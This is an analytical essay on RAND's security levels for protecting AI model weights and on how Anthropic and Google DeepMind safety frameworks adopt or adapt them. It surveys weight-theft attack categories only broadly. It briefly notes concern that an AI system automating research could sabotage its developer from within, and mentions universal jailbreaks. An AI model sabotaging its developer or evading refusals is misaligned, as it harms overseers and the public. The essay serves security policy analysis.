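A different panel might also have scored the human attacks differently. The experts in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, whereas bribery and extortion both score 1 for amateurs in the 2024 table. Part of the difference is probably because the study concerned techniques, which leak through people more easily than weights do.

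### Where the experts agreed and where they split

The experts largely agreed on what belongs at SL1 and SL2. They differed over the details of SL3, which some wanted slightly stricter and others slightly looser. They disagreed about what was possible at SL4 and SL5. Some told RAND that the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

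The 2026 panel also agreed on the two lowest levels and argued over the costs of the higher ones, which is unsurprising given the evidence available. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that security researchers see tens of thousands of amateur and opportunistic attacks every year, but that there is "huge uncertainty" about what the strongest attackers can do.

Nevo thought known attacks had clearly disproved the idea that standard industry practice is enough against the most capable states. Nevo considered the opposite view, that no defence is enough, slightly exaggerated, because countries have sometimes failed to get secrets they wanted. The optimists in the report held a stronger position than the one Nevo said the attacks had disproved. They thought SL3 was enough, and because SL3 goes well beyond standard industry practice, breaches at companies with ordinary defences do not refute them.

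The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical break-ins, supply chains and human spies. They were especially divided over side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces such as a machine's power use, and over whether attackers have large stocks of zero-days. Most agreed that nobody really knew about AI-specific attacks. Agreement was growing that insiders are a serious risk.

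The experts disagreed particularly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the company cut this number to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. For SL3, RAND suggested limits of 20 to 100 people, depending on the kind of access, which gave each side part of what it wanted. RAND also argued that better interfaces would make the choice easier.

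The experts agreed more easily on which measures to include in a benchmark than on which ones improve security most. A company that cannot afford every measure therefore gets little help in deciding which to adopt first. The main exception is good basic infrastructure, which many experts independently singled out because it lets a security team see what is happening and implement other measures.

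### Who stood to gain

Eighteen of the 32 experts worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, the organisations the levels are meant for. RAND needed them because few other people know how researchers use the weights from day to day. But a company has an interest in a level it already meets, and a large company might welcome requirements that its smaller rivals can't afford. Its security staff may prefer demanding levels, which help them argue for a bigger team.

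RAND did not publish the experts' answers by group, so readers cannot tell whether any of these interests affected the result. The finished lists do not seem designed to be easy for AI companies to meet, since RAND thought that none of the companies could yet reach SL5.

Experts' backgrounds can influence their answers even when they have nothing to gain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted whether advanced physical protection was worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered it essential for defending against states. If the 2024 experts were divided in the same way, a panel with more than six national security officials might have produced different benchmarks for SL4 and SL5.

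Dan Lahav, a co-author, also had a commercial interest in the subject. He is chief executive of Irregular, a security firm that serves AI developers, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, the firm's page about the report. From SL3 upwards, the benchmarks call for a well-funded outside team to attack the company's defences, so security firms may benefit if developers adopt the levels. RAND listed Lahav's affiliation at the front of the report.

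RAND did not say whose gifts paid for the report. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose focus areas include risks from advanced AI, was one large donor in that period. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* lists $2.5 million more in April 2024, the month before the report came out.

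The three gifts totalled $18.5 million, and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend them as he saw fit. He put money into a technology policy training programme, a research fund for emerging technology and security, and a centre for China studies, among other things. It is not clear whether any of it paid for the report on model weights, but Matheny co-wrote the interim version. In the final report, RAND thanked eleven people for help with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking, including Matheny and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

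Critics have raised wider concerns about these connections, including Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that during his time in the White House, from March 2021 to June 2022, Matheny hired staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Both he and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. Some people called these ties a conflict of interest.

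A letter to RAND published by the Senate Commerce Committee alleged that RAND had close ties to big technology companies and had helped draft the White House executive order on AI that covered the security of model weights. The letter cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, whereas a RAND spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

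These criticisms concern hiring and the executive order, and do not show that a donor or an AI company changed a score or a benchmark. RAND says in *How We're Funded* that it has more than 380 funders, publishes a list of them, and keeps its research free of commercial and political bias whoever pays for it. Most of its research money comes from governments and other public or nonprofit bodies.

RAND also requires its researchers to disclose conflicts of interest. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Michael Vermeer of RAND reviewed the report. Reviewers can judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence they see, but RAND did not say whether either of them saw the experts' individual answers.

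## What was left out of the published levels

RAND did not publish a list of what it withheld, so readers have to infer the omissions from the text and from Nevo's interviews. In the conversation with Rodriguez and Harris, Rodriguez said that Nevo couldn't talk about the most advanced recent hacks, and asked for the most surprising one that Nevo was "allowed to talk about". When Rodriguez asked whether the leading AI companies had adopted one basic measure, Nevo would not discuss any specific company.

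RAND may have left a detail out of the text to keep it secret, to leave it to each company's judgement, or because nobody knew it.

### How private knowledge became public text

RAND made confidential knowledge publishable in at least five ways. It removed names, averaged opinions, used public cases in place of private ones, referred readers to government rules that are partly secret, and stated aims without saying how to achieve them.

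Governments use isolated networks for classified work, and many of these networks automatically test for accidental connections to the internet. RAND reports that such networks had about 300 unintended communications a year, but identifies its source only as "one expert". Anonymity protects the expert's career and perhaps the agency, but it also prevents readers from asking what the figure counts. The isolation fails almost every day if the figure describes a single network, but only about once in three years per network if it is the total for 1,000 networks. These readings would lead a developer to very different conclusions about how far to trust the isolated network that SL5 requires.

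The experts' views on model extraction, which means working out a model's weights from its answers, ranged "from very easy to obviously infeasible", but the table of scores gives only one averaged number for each class of attacker. If five experts score an attack 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, the average is 3, the same as if all five had said 3. Readers can't tell from the average who gave which score, even if a high score came from someone who knows of a secret success.

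If experts agree that an attack works about half the time, a company can buy a defence in proportion. If they are split between trivial and impossible, it may do better to pay for research into who is right. For model extraction, RAND described the split in words and called for more research. Averaging hurts users most where RAND published only the score, because they can't tell whether the experts agreed.

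RAND's Appendix A illustrates the attacks with public cases. Where RAND could not offer direct evidence of an attack, it used "similar or analogous examples", some of which differ substantially from the attack in question. For instance, the category "organizationally approved access" includes attacks in which an organisation secretly takes money to let an outsider in, but the example is Carnivore, a tool that the FBI used around 2000 to monitor internet traffic with a court's permission. A company can learn little from a court-approved wiretap about how its own executives might come to sell access.

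Using public cases protects the people and operations involved in private ones, and lets anyone check the examples. A reader can find, for instance, that Appendix A calls Kim Philby an MI5 executive, although he worked for MI6. But even well-documented cases can be incomplete. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris about the SolarWinds hack, in which a Russian espionage group put a backdoor into 18,000 organisations through a supplier's software updates. Investigators know which networks the group entered but not everything it took, because governments classify such information and companies often play down the damage. Public cases of human spying are even rarer, because both sides prefer not to discuss them. A reader who judged the threats by the number of public examples would probably overestimate the threat from software relative to the threat from people.

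The clearest reference to partly secret rules is at SL5, where RAND calls for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret and "Sensitive Compartmented Information", the label for material that could reveal intelligence sources and methods. Because RAND refers to the rules, it doesn't have to print them, and the requirement stays current when the government changes them. American intelligence agencies publish some of these rules, such as the specifications for secure rooms, but restrict others. A developer without cleared staff therefore can't read everything it is supposed to match, and a foreign developer may never be able to. SL3 doesn't have this problem, because it draws on NIST rules that anyone can download.

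The SL5 benchmark also includes "eight independent security layers" without an example of eight that would qualify. This avoids giving attackers a ready-made design, but it leaves room for developers to inflate their count. One developer might count a guard, a locked door and a camera as three layers, while another counts them as one. RAND requires each layer to hold when all the others have failed, which prevents some of this inflation but doesn't help a security team find eight layers that qualify.

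RAND thought that recommendations had to fit each system's circumstances, and much of SL5 depended on products that did not exist. These reasons probably explain the gap more than secrecy does. At SL3, where the technology was available, RAND went into far more detail. It described which data should pass in and out of an interface for fine-tuning a model, and suggested an output limit of 400 kilobytes an hour for a server where researchers run their own code.

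### What is missing altogether

RAND did not say which level any developer had reached, only that many organisations already had many of the measures in place, especially those at the lower levels. In the August 2024 interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies that took security most seriously. That is more than the SL3 benchmark allows, so by Nevo's account even those companies missed at least one item on its list.

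Nevo could say this without naming a company, which suggests that RAND could have published more about the industry as a whole, such as how many developers had adopted each SL3 measure. But there are very few frontier developers, and a count of zero for any measure would reveal that every one of them lacked it.

The report also doesn't show how any developer arranges its computers, networks and copies of the weights. RAND considered five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal use, a public API, and installation on a customer's premises. It did not describe how any company connects or separates these settings, so readers can't see where a less secure copy might remain.

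Appendix A includes breaches at Google and Microsoft, but no case in which someone tried to take a frontier model's weights from the developer's own systems. Perhaps nobody had tried, nobody had noticed an attempt, or the companies involved had not allowed RAND to mention one. The benchmarks would not necessarily reveal such cases, because from SL2 upwards a company reports severe breaches to law enforcement and "other relevant stakeholders", which need not include the public.

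The last large omission is a ranking of the measures. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the report contains 167 recommended measures. It identifies seven as urgent and feasible within about a year, but does not rank the rest. The reason was disagreement among the experts over which measures matter most, not secrecy. Nevo also doubted that a general ranking makes sense, because an attacker will use whichever route a company has neglected, so each company's most important defence is the one it lacks. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also declined to rank measures within a level, saying that priorities depend on each organisation's circumstances.

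Nevo's point is a good reason not to publish a single ranking for everyone, but the lack of any weighting still makes the lists harder to use. The SL2 table includes both shredding printed documents and keeping track of copies of the weights. A company that has done only the first and one that has done only the second would each be one item short. RAND says in its commentary that centralising copies is critical because many other controls depend on it, but the table does not show this.

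### Whether the list helps attackers

A public list of 38 ways to steal a model, with estimates of who can use each one, might help an attacker choose among them. If even senior security experts can learn from the list about the tools that states use, an attacker can presumably learn something from it too.

The levels also show what a company is not prepared for. RAND states that SL2 does not cover insiders, so a company that announces it is at SL2 tells rivals that bribing an employee may work. Similarly, if a company is known to follow the suggested SL3 timetable for updates, outsiders can tell that a critical flaw may stay open on its production systems for up to a week. In both examples the harm comes from combining RAND's text with a fact about a particular company. The company can avoid most of it by keeping its actual settings private, though announcing its level still reveals some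 of its weaknesses.

The list alone would help some attackers more than others. The strongest intelligence services invented some of these methods and would gain little from a summary. Amateurs could learn a good deal, but they lack the people and money for the more demanding attacks. The most likely beneficiaries are in between, such as a criminal group or a firm of industrial spies that could afford a method it had not considered. Even they would find only definitions, comments and references to published cases, and would still have to develop the attack.

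Defenders have more to gain from a list of 38 attacks than attackers do, because defenders need to cover every route, while an attacker needs only one that works. A criminal group that already has a good method learns little from the other 37, but a company that has prepared for 37 may learn about the one it overlooked. RAND thought many companies might be overlooking the eight attacks that are probably feasible only for states.

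RAND also published the levels because it wanted companies and policymakers to have a shared understanding, which required a document that both could read. It warned that some measures could take years to put in place, so developers needed to know about them well before their models became dangerous. Publication also lets more people notice mistakes, such as the SL5 benchmark's reference to a FIPS 140-3 level that doesn't exist.

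Publication still carries some risk for the people who supplied the detail, even after that detail is removed. Only six of RAND's experts were national security officials, so a remark about Top Secret networks has few likely sources. A careful reader can also find attacks whose only public precedent is an analogous case, and infer from RAND's rules for including attacks that experts vouched for them in private or thought them likely. That reader learns that somebody takes the attack seriously, but not who carried it out or how. These risks are small compared with the benefit to a company that had never considered the attack, and RAND was probably right to accept them.

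### The older argument about secrecy

Victorian locksmiths had much the same dispute. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs picked two famous English locks in London, and some people objected that discussing the flaws would help burglars. A treatise on locks edited by Charles Tomlinson argued in 1853 that burglars already knew far more than such a discussion could teach them.

Thirty years later Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist, set out the rule that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures its design. Only the key, the short piece of information that unlocks a message, should have to stay secret. An army that loses a key can replace it the same day, but replacing a cipher machine takes years. Cryptographers still follow Kerckhoffs's principle, partly because a public design lets friendly experts find its flaws.

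RAND's own examples of the risks of secrecy include TETRA, a radio standard that police forces in many countries use. Its designers kept the encryption secret, and the public did not learn until 2023 that the export version had contained a deliberate weakness since 1995.

In another of RAND's examples, secrecy both helped and harmed users of encryption. By 1974, researchers at IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers that the US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew about. The NSA used it to strengthen the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for general use, but did not explain the changes. Outsiders worked out the technique only in the late 1980s. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the vast majority of earlier encryption methods were vulnerable to it. Secrecy protected people who used the new standard but left users of most other ciphers exposed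 for about 15 years.

Experts may have recommended some of RAND's measures because of incidents that nobody can disclose. A company that adopts such a measure gets the protection without the explanation. If the company has to cut costs, it may drop that measure first, because it can see no reason for it.

Kerckhoffs's principle applies less neatly to a data centre than to a cipher. A cipher can stay secure when everything except its key is public, because the key is too long to guess. Guard patrols and programmes for detecting disloyal staff have no equivalent of a key. A company can quickly change a guard timetable that an attacker has learned, but repairing a weakness in the building or the chips may take years, and publishing the weakness in the meantime mostly helps attackers. Secrecy also slows attackers, since they have to explore an unfamiliar layout and may set off an alarm.

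The benchmarks combine robust design with secrecy. At SL3, the outside specialists who test the defences receive the system's design and code, so they can check whether the defences hold against someone who already knows how they work. At SL4, the company also treats details of its security system as sensitive. It seems right for a company to build defences that would survive exposure before it tries to keep them secret.

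### Nuclear sites and smart cards

Two older systems make the outline of a threat public but restrict the details. One protects American nuclear sites, and the other tests the smart-card chips in bank cards and passports.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires nuclear power plant operators to defend against a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers they must be able to stop. The public version, in federal regulations at 10 CFR 73.1, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die and may have help from an insider. It also covers vehicle bombs and cyber attacks, but does not give the number of attackers or the size of the bomb. The commission puts such details in restricted guidance, which operators' staff may see if they need it for their work and pass background checks. The commission also stages mock attacks at the plants at least every three years.

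The public outline lets outsiders argue about which kinds of attack the rule should cover. When the commission revised the rule in 2007, critics could see that it left out deliberate attacks by aircraft and asked for them to be included, but the commission refused. Outsiders could not argue in the same way about the number of attackers, because that figure was not public. They depend instead on bodies with access, such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2006 it reported that the commission's staff had changed some proposals after the nuclear industry objected to them. The staff attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence, but the auditors concluded that the process made it look as if the threat had been fitted to what the industry thought it could afford to stop.

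RAND published the kind of figures that the nuclear regulator keeps secret, stating that an OC3 operation has about ten experienced people and $1 million. The figures do little harm while they describe a broad class of attacker. They become more sensitive when a company adopts SL3 as its target, because they then indicate roughly how large an attack its defences are meant to withstand.

Smart-card makers use the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. It has five levels of vulnerability testing, and the highest covers attackers with "high" attack potential. A European group that includes card makers, test laboratories and certification bodies publishes a method for rating attacks on cards. Laboratories score each attack by the time, expertise, equipment, sample cards and inside knowledge it takes, and a higher score means the attack requires a stronger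 attacker. The group also keeps a catalogue of attack methods that it shares only with its members. The laboratories use it to decide what to try on a new card.

The method scores the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of repeating it, while RAND's feasibility scores combine the two into one number.

| System | What is public | What is restricted | Who sees the restricted part |
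|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear sites | The kinds of attacker and attack | Numbers of attackers, weapons and other details | The regulator, and operators' staff who need it and pass checks |
| Smart cards | Levels of testing and the method for rating attacks | The catalogue of attack methods | Members of the group, including test laboratories |
| RAND's levels | Attacker classes, attacks, scores and benchmarks | No shared document | Each expert or company keeps its own knowledge |

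### What a restricted annex would add

RAND expected companies to adjust its public scores using their own private information, which each company now has to do alone. A restricted annex, open to developers' security teams, assessors and some officials, would let them start from the same information.

It could contain the private cases behind the list of attacks, in enough detail to show what the attackers had to do and which defences failed. It could also describe sets of four or eight layers that had survived serious tests and record which measures made a difference. This might eventually settle some of the experts' disagreements. Assessors would probably gain the most, because two firms that test AI developers may each rely on whatever their own staff know, while laboratories that test smart cards can try the same list of attacks.

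The smart-card group is a more realistic model than the nuclear one, because companies and laboratories could form such a group without waiting for a regulator or a new law. But they would need to agree on who could join, since every added member would make leaks more likely and a narrow membership might exclude small developers and most foreign ones.

The annex would be worth stealing, since it would describe in one place how defences at AI companies fail. RAND reports that Chinese state hackers have several times obtained software flaws that the NSA was using, years before the public heard of them. In one case they had the flaw for at least four years before anyone found out. If the NSA could not keep such things secret, a club of AI companies would struggle to do better. The club could limit the damage by leaving out company names and any weakness that a member had not yet repaired.

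Even without an annex, RAND could publish the number of experts behind each score and how widely their answers varied, at least for OC1 and OC2. Most of the evidence about those attackers is public, so an unusually high or low answer would probably not reveal a secret. Such an answer about state attackers might, and the experts also disagreed most on the scores for those attackers.

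## How AI developers' safety frameworks use the levels

A developer can name SL3 or SL4 in its safety framework without promising to reach it. Developers cite RAND's work in these documents for four different purposes:

- As a source of measures. The developer takes safeguards from RAND's lists and chooses which ones to adopt.
- As a recommended minimum for the industry. The developer names a level that every company with a sufficiently dangerous model ought to reach, but does not undertake to reach it alone.
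- As a binding commitment. The developer promises to reach a level before it trains or releases a certain kind of model, and to stop if it can't. The promise binds only as long as the company keeps its policy unchanged.
- As a reason why it cannot meet a commitment alone. The developer points to RAND's account of how hard a level is to reach.

None of the frameworks compared here unconditionally commits its developer to reaching one of RAND's levels. Some developers have made firm promises about security, and some have named RAND's levels, but the firm promises refer to the developers' own standards.

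### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, eight months before RAND's final report. The policy introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic classified Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2. ASL-3 would apply to a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

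ASL-3 and SL3 are easy to confuse, but Anthropic's levels are based on what a model can do and RAND's on who might attack. An ASL also includes safeguards unrelated to theft, such as filters on what customers can ask. The scales overlap on security. Under the 2023 version of ASL-3, non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the weights, and states should be able to do so only at significant expense. The non-state category excludes about ten groups with the resources or backing of a state.

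Anthropic made a binding commitment to have ASL-3 security in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, and to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced its defences. The security measures came from then-unpublished RAND work by Nevo, Lahav and others, whom Anthropic consulted. Anthropic described its security appendix as a summary "based on a forthcoming report" by them, and promised a fuller list once that report was out.

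Much of the appendix matches what RAND later published. For ASL-3, Anthropic listed central storage of the weights, access through managed interfaces instead of downloads, controls that require more than one person to act, honeypots, and a team of testers who can see the system's design and code. All of these are in RAND's SL3 benchmark. For ASL-2, Anthropic went further than RAND by promising a programme to detect insider threats, which RAND's SL2 does not aim to stop.

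Anthropic called the items "themes" and did not include numbers like those RAND later suggested. For example, it required limits on how often each login could query the model but did not specify a limit, so even a very high one would have met the requirement.

### From the companies to RAND and back

Some of the ideas in RAND's benchmarks came from AI companies and later returned to them as guidance. RAND based its draft benchmarks partly on what people at frontier AI companies told it, and Anthropic's Jason Clinton was among its experts. Anthropic used the draft for its policy in 2023, when it had already started to put the ASL-3 measures in place. By 2025, Anthropic was listing the published report as "existing guidance" for companies to follow.

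When the same measure appears in Anthropic's policy and in RAND's benchmark, this may reflect a single judgement that the measure works, not two independent ones. Honeypots, for example, appear in both documents even though many of RAND's experts thought them ineffective. A company may have told RAND that it was already using them, or it may have adopted them because RAND suggested them, and neither document shows which happened.

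When a developer reports that its defences fit RAND's description of SL3, part of the reason may be that RAND based the description on companies like it. This circularity is common when practitioners help to write guidance, and it does some good because companies are more likely to adopt measures that somebody has already tried. It matters most for SL2 and SL3. RAND's panel also included national security officials, who added knowledge that the companies lacked. Their influence was probably greatest at SL4 and SL5, where the benchmarks go far beyond what companies were doing.

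### From listed measures to named attackers

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in October 2024, after RAND's final report, and its wording is close to RAND's in places. It redefined ASL-2 security as a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", while RAND's goal for SL2 is to thwart "most professional opportunistic efforts". Anthropic's version omits "professional", so it could describe a lower bar, though Anthropic may not have intended one.

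Anthropic also stopped prescribing particular ASL-3 safeguards and instead stated the result they should achieve, so that it could adapt the safeguards as it learned more. In RAND's terms, it moved from a benchmark to a security goal. A company that commits to a goal can't excuse a theft by showing that it had implemented every safeguard on a list. But outsiders can check less, because they can't observe whether a system would withstand a criminal group.

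Anthropic published some of the missing detail on its website at the same time, in a non-binding description of its plans. Nobody would have permanent, highly privileged access to the weights. An employee who needed access would have to give a reason, use a hardware security key and get a colleague's approval, and the access would expire. Anthropic also planned to plant fake model weights as honeypots and to sweep its offices for listening devices. The description has much in common with SL3 but again contains almost no figures. For instance, devices that fell behind on critical updates would lose access, but Anthropic did not say after how many days.

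Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025) tied the company only loosely to RAND's report. It listed *Securing AI Model Weights* among the guidance with which Anthropic would align "where appropriate", along with advice from American and allied security agencies, an international standard for managing AI (ISO 42001), and a large American catalogue of security controls (NIST 800-53). The policy did not name any of RAND's levels, and it left Anthropic to decide what was appropriate. Anthropic treated the report as a source of security measures, but its actual commitment was to ASL-3.

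Anthropic gave one figure that can be compared with RAND's. It expected ASL-3 to require about 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security or "security-adjacent" tasks. RAND suggested two dozen people or 5 per cent of staff for SL3, whichever is larger. For a company of 1,000 people, this means 50 to 100 employees under Anthropic's policy and 50 under RAND's benchmark. Anthropic's range goes higher but covers a wider group of people, so it is not necessarily more demanding.

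The policy also required ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by states, for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. This roughly corresponds to SL4, but Anthropic had not yet worked out which measures ASL-4 would involve. Under the policy, Anthropic might also lower its own requirements if a competitor passed the same capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and put the world at serious risk.

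### Which insiders ASL-3 covers

In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic included "internal employees" among the attackers that ASL-3 security should stop. In a footnote, it promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. This was consistent with RAND, which also left most state operations to SL4.

Six weeks later, on 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) changed the footnote. ASL-3 now covered only "basic" insider risk and excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, as well as any insiders working for a state. The new definitions classify insiders by their access to the systems that process model weights, regardless of skill. A sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access, and a basic insider has neither. An untrained employee who can request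 access therefore counts as "sophisticated".

RAND's SL3 covers the people whom version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left out, since the OC3 attackers it is meant to stop include insiders who already have significant access. After the change, a company could meet ASL-3 without an adequate defence against a researcher who works with the weights every day. The main text still listed "internal employees" as covered, and only a footnote specified which ones.

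Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. It required ASL-3 because a model might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It thought the main danger was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets around a model's refusals, than through theft. It thought employees added little to the risk because few were capable of stealing the weights. For models that could automate AI research, it was mainly worried that the AI system itself would sabotage the company from within.

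The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, because anyone with an account can look for a jailbreak, while only a small group of vetted employees can reach the weights. The argument about numbers is weaker, because one thief can supply everybody else, as happened with the Miqu leak. Even a small group can be a substantial risk, as in Nevo's example of 50 mostly trustworthy employees.

The new scope also leaves unclear whether ASL-3 should stop a criminal group that bribes an employee to copy the weights. Organised criminals remained on the list of attackers that ASL-3 should stop, but employees with access to the weights did not. Such a theft is a realistic possibility, given how highly RAND's experts scored bribery for the OC3 class.

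Anthropic called the change "a minor revision", and it may have altered little in practice, because many controls, such as requiring a colleague's approval, work against both dishonest employees and outsiders who steal an employee's login. But the change did narrow Anthropic's commitment. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month, so the narrower definition applied from the start. An announcement that a model has ASL-3 protection does not imply that the company has reached SL3.

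### SL5 as an obstacle and SL4 as advice

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that ASL-3 had proved feasible at reasonable cost, but that one company might find it impossible to meet the requirements for more capable models. To show the scale of the problem, it quoted RAND's statements that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It instead separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

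The quotations are accurate, except that Anthropic called SL5 a "security standard", which RAND says it is not. But they support only part of the argument. RAND called SL5, but not SL4, impossible in 2024. Anthropic's earlier policy required protection against states for its highest threshold and said that more might be needed. That minimum is closer to SL4, which RAND thought very demanding but did not rule out. RAND also expected that SL5 might take about five years to develop, which is as much a reason to start early as not to promise it.

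RAND and Anthropic also described different kinds of help. RAND thought a developer would need national security agencies because they know how the strongest attackers work. Anthropic was largely concerned with competitors, and argued that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Restraint by competitors would not produce secure hardware, so it could not replace help from the agencies, which would not stop a competitor from releasing its model. Anthropic's point about competition may well be right, since the SL4 restrictions would slow a company's research, but it does not depend on RAND's findings about SL5.

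Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It includes a table that lists several capability thresholds, with Anthropic's own plan for each beside its recommendations for the industry. The phrase "roughly in line with RAND SL4" appears twice, both times in the industry recommendations.

The first case is a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced groups are unlikely to misuse or steal such a model, which would probably mean security near SL4. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. If ASL-3 still means what it meant in version 2.2, the plan's minimum does not protect against some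 employees or against the leading state hackers that the recommendation covers.

The second case is a model that could fully automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. Anthropic's plan includes "moonshot" research projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers, and it reported in April 2026 that it had launched them. It also plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. These projects are ambitious, but Anthropic could complete them without reaching any particular level of security.

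Anthropic's recommendation for this second case takes a much broader view of insiders than version 2.2 did. Developers should ensure that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, would get little help from the model in causing a catastrophe. This covers more than theft, since such people could misuse the model without copying it. The recommendation is again part of Anthropic's advice for the industry.

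Anthropic also made the need for SL4 depend on the strongest plausible attackers who are not part of a credible agreement to follow the recommendations. If two rival countries joined such an agreement and each could verify that the other was keeping to it, their developers would no longer have to treat each other's governments as threats. Security below SL4 might then be enough, though RAND's definition of SL4 would not change.

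Anthropic comes closest to a binding commitment in an appendix. If it has a model that passes the automated research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument, along the lines of its recommendations, that the risk is contained. It will also try to match competitors' safety measures if it has strong evidence that all those with such models have strong measures in place. SL4 could therefore become part of a real commitment, but only when Anthropic is confident about what its competitors are doing, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to know.

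The recommendations still have some effect without a promise. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, discussing whether it believes it has crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the corresponding recommendations. A company that has recommended SL4 to everyone will find it awkward to report falling well short of SL4 itself. Anthropic says it hopes publicity about such gaps will encourage better policy. However, it requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and has significant redactions, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

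### Google DeepMind's recommendations for the whole field

Google DeepMind published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024, about two weeks before RAND announced its final report. The framework had its own five security tiers, numbered 0 to 4, starting with ordinary industry practice. Version 2.0, from February 2025, used RAND's levels instead and recommended security "generally aligned with" one of them for each dangerous capability.

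An earlier version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Google DeepMind set higher levels for AI research because it reasoned that someone who stole an automated AI researcher, and had enough computing power, could use it to build far more dangerous models in a short time. Version 3.0, from September 2025, still referred to RAND's levels and added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

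Google DeepMind presented these levels as advice to the whole field. It argued that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer with a similar model adopts them, and that its own adoption could depend on what others did. The framework's recommendation of SL2 for a certain kind of model is a judgement about what the risk requires, so Google's own models might have more or less protection than that.

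The argument for collective action is that one developer can reduce the overall risk of theft much less alone than all developers can together. Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is about 27 per cent. If one developer cuts its risk to 1 per cent, that chance falls only to about 20 per cent. If all three do so, it falls to about 3 per cent. One developer's effort benefits society even less if the thieves move on to a weaker target.

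But by the same numbers, one company's effort still has some value. It matters more when the company is ahead, because for some months there is no equivalent model to steal elsewhere. A developer in that position is least convincing when it uses recommendations for the whole field as an excuse. Anthropic's appendix makes an exception for this case.

### A level between SL2 and SL3

Google DeepMind's choice of SL2 for weapons is hard to reconcile with RAND's definitions. A well-funded terrorist group seeking a model's help with a biological weapon would belong to OC3, which SL2 does not aim to stop. Anthropic required ASL-3 for a similar capability in 2025, and its list of attackers included terrorists and organised criminals.

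Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, reportedly uses a "Security Level 2+". RAND has no such level, and no class of attacker between OC2 and OC3 for it to match. The plus sign could mean any of three things:

- The developer has all the SL2 measures and some from SL3. This describes a list, and outsiders would need to know which measures it includes.
- The developer aims to stop some OC3 attackers but not others, such as criminals but not insiders with access to the weights.
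- The developer has SL2 with a margin of safety, perhaps because attackers have become more capable since 2024.

A half-step between SL2 and SL3 suggests that the gap between them is too large for some of the risks developers have in mind. A company may decide that a risk justifies SL3's defences against outside criminals but not its restrictions on researchers. Anthropic's standard after May 2025 was also somewhere between SL2 and SL3 in RAND's terms, because the company had removed employees with access from the threats ASL-3 covers.

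RAND could split SL3 into one level for outside criminals and another for insiders. This would let developers describe their defences more exactly, but it would also make it easier for them to stop at the cheaper one. If RAND's reasons for combining the two are sound, a company that skips defences against insiders saves less than it expects and also weakens its defence against criminals. Either way, a developer that uses "2+" should name the attackers it expects to stop, because readers may recognise RAND's scale in the label but can't tell from it what the defences cover.

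### Frameworks that do not name a level

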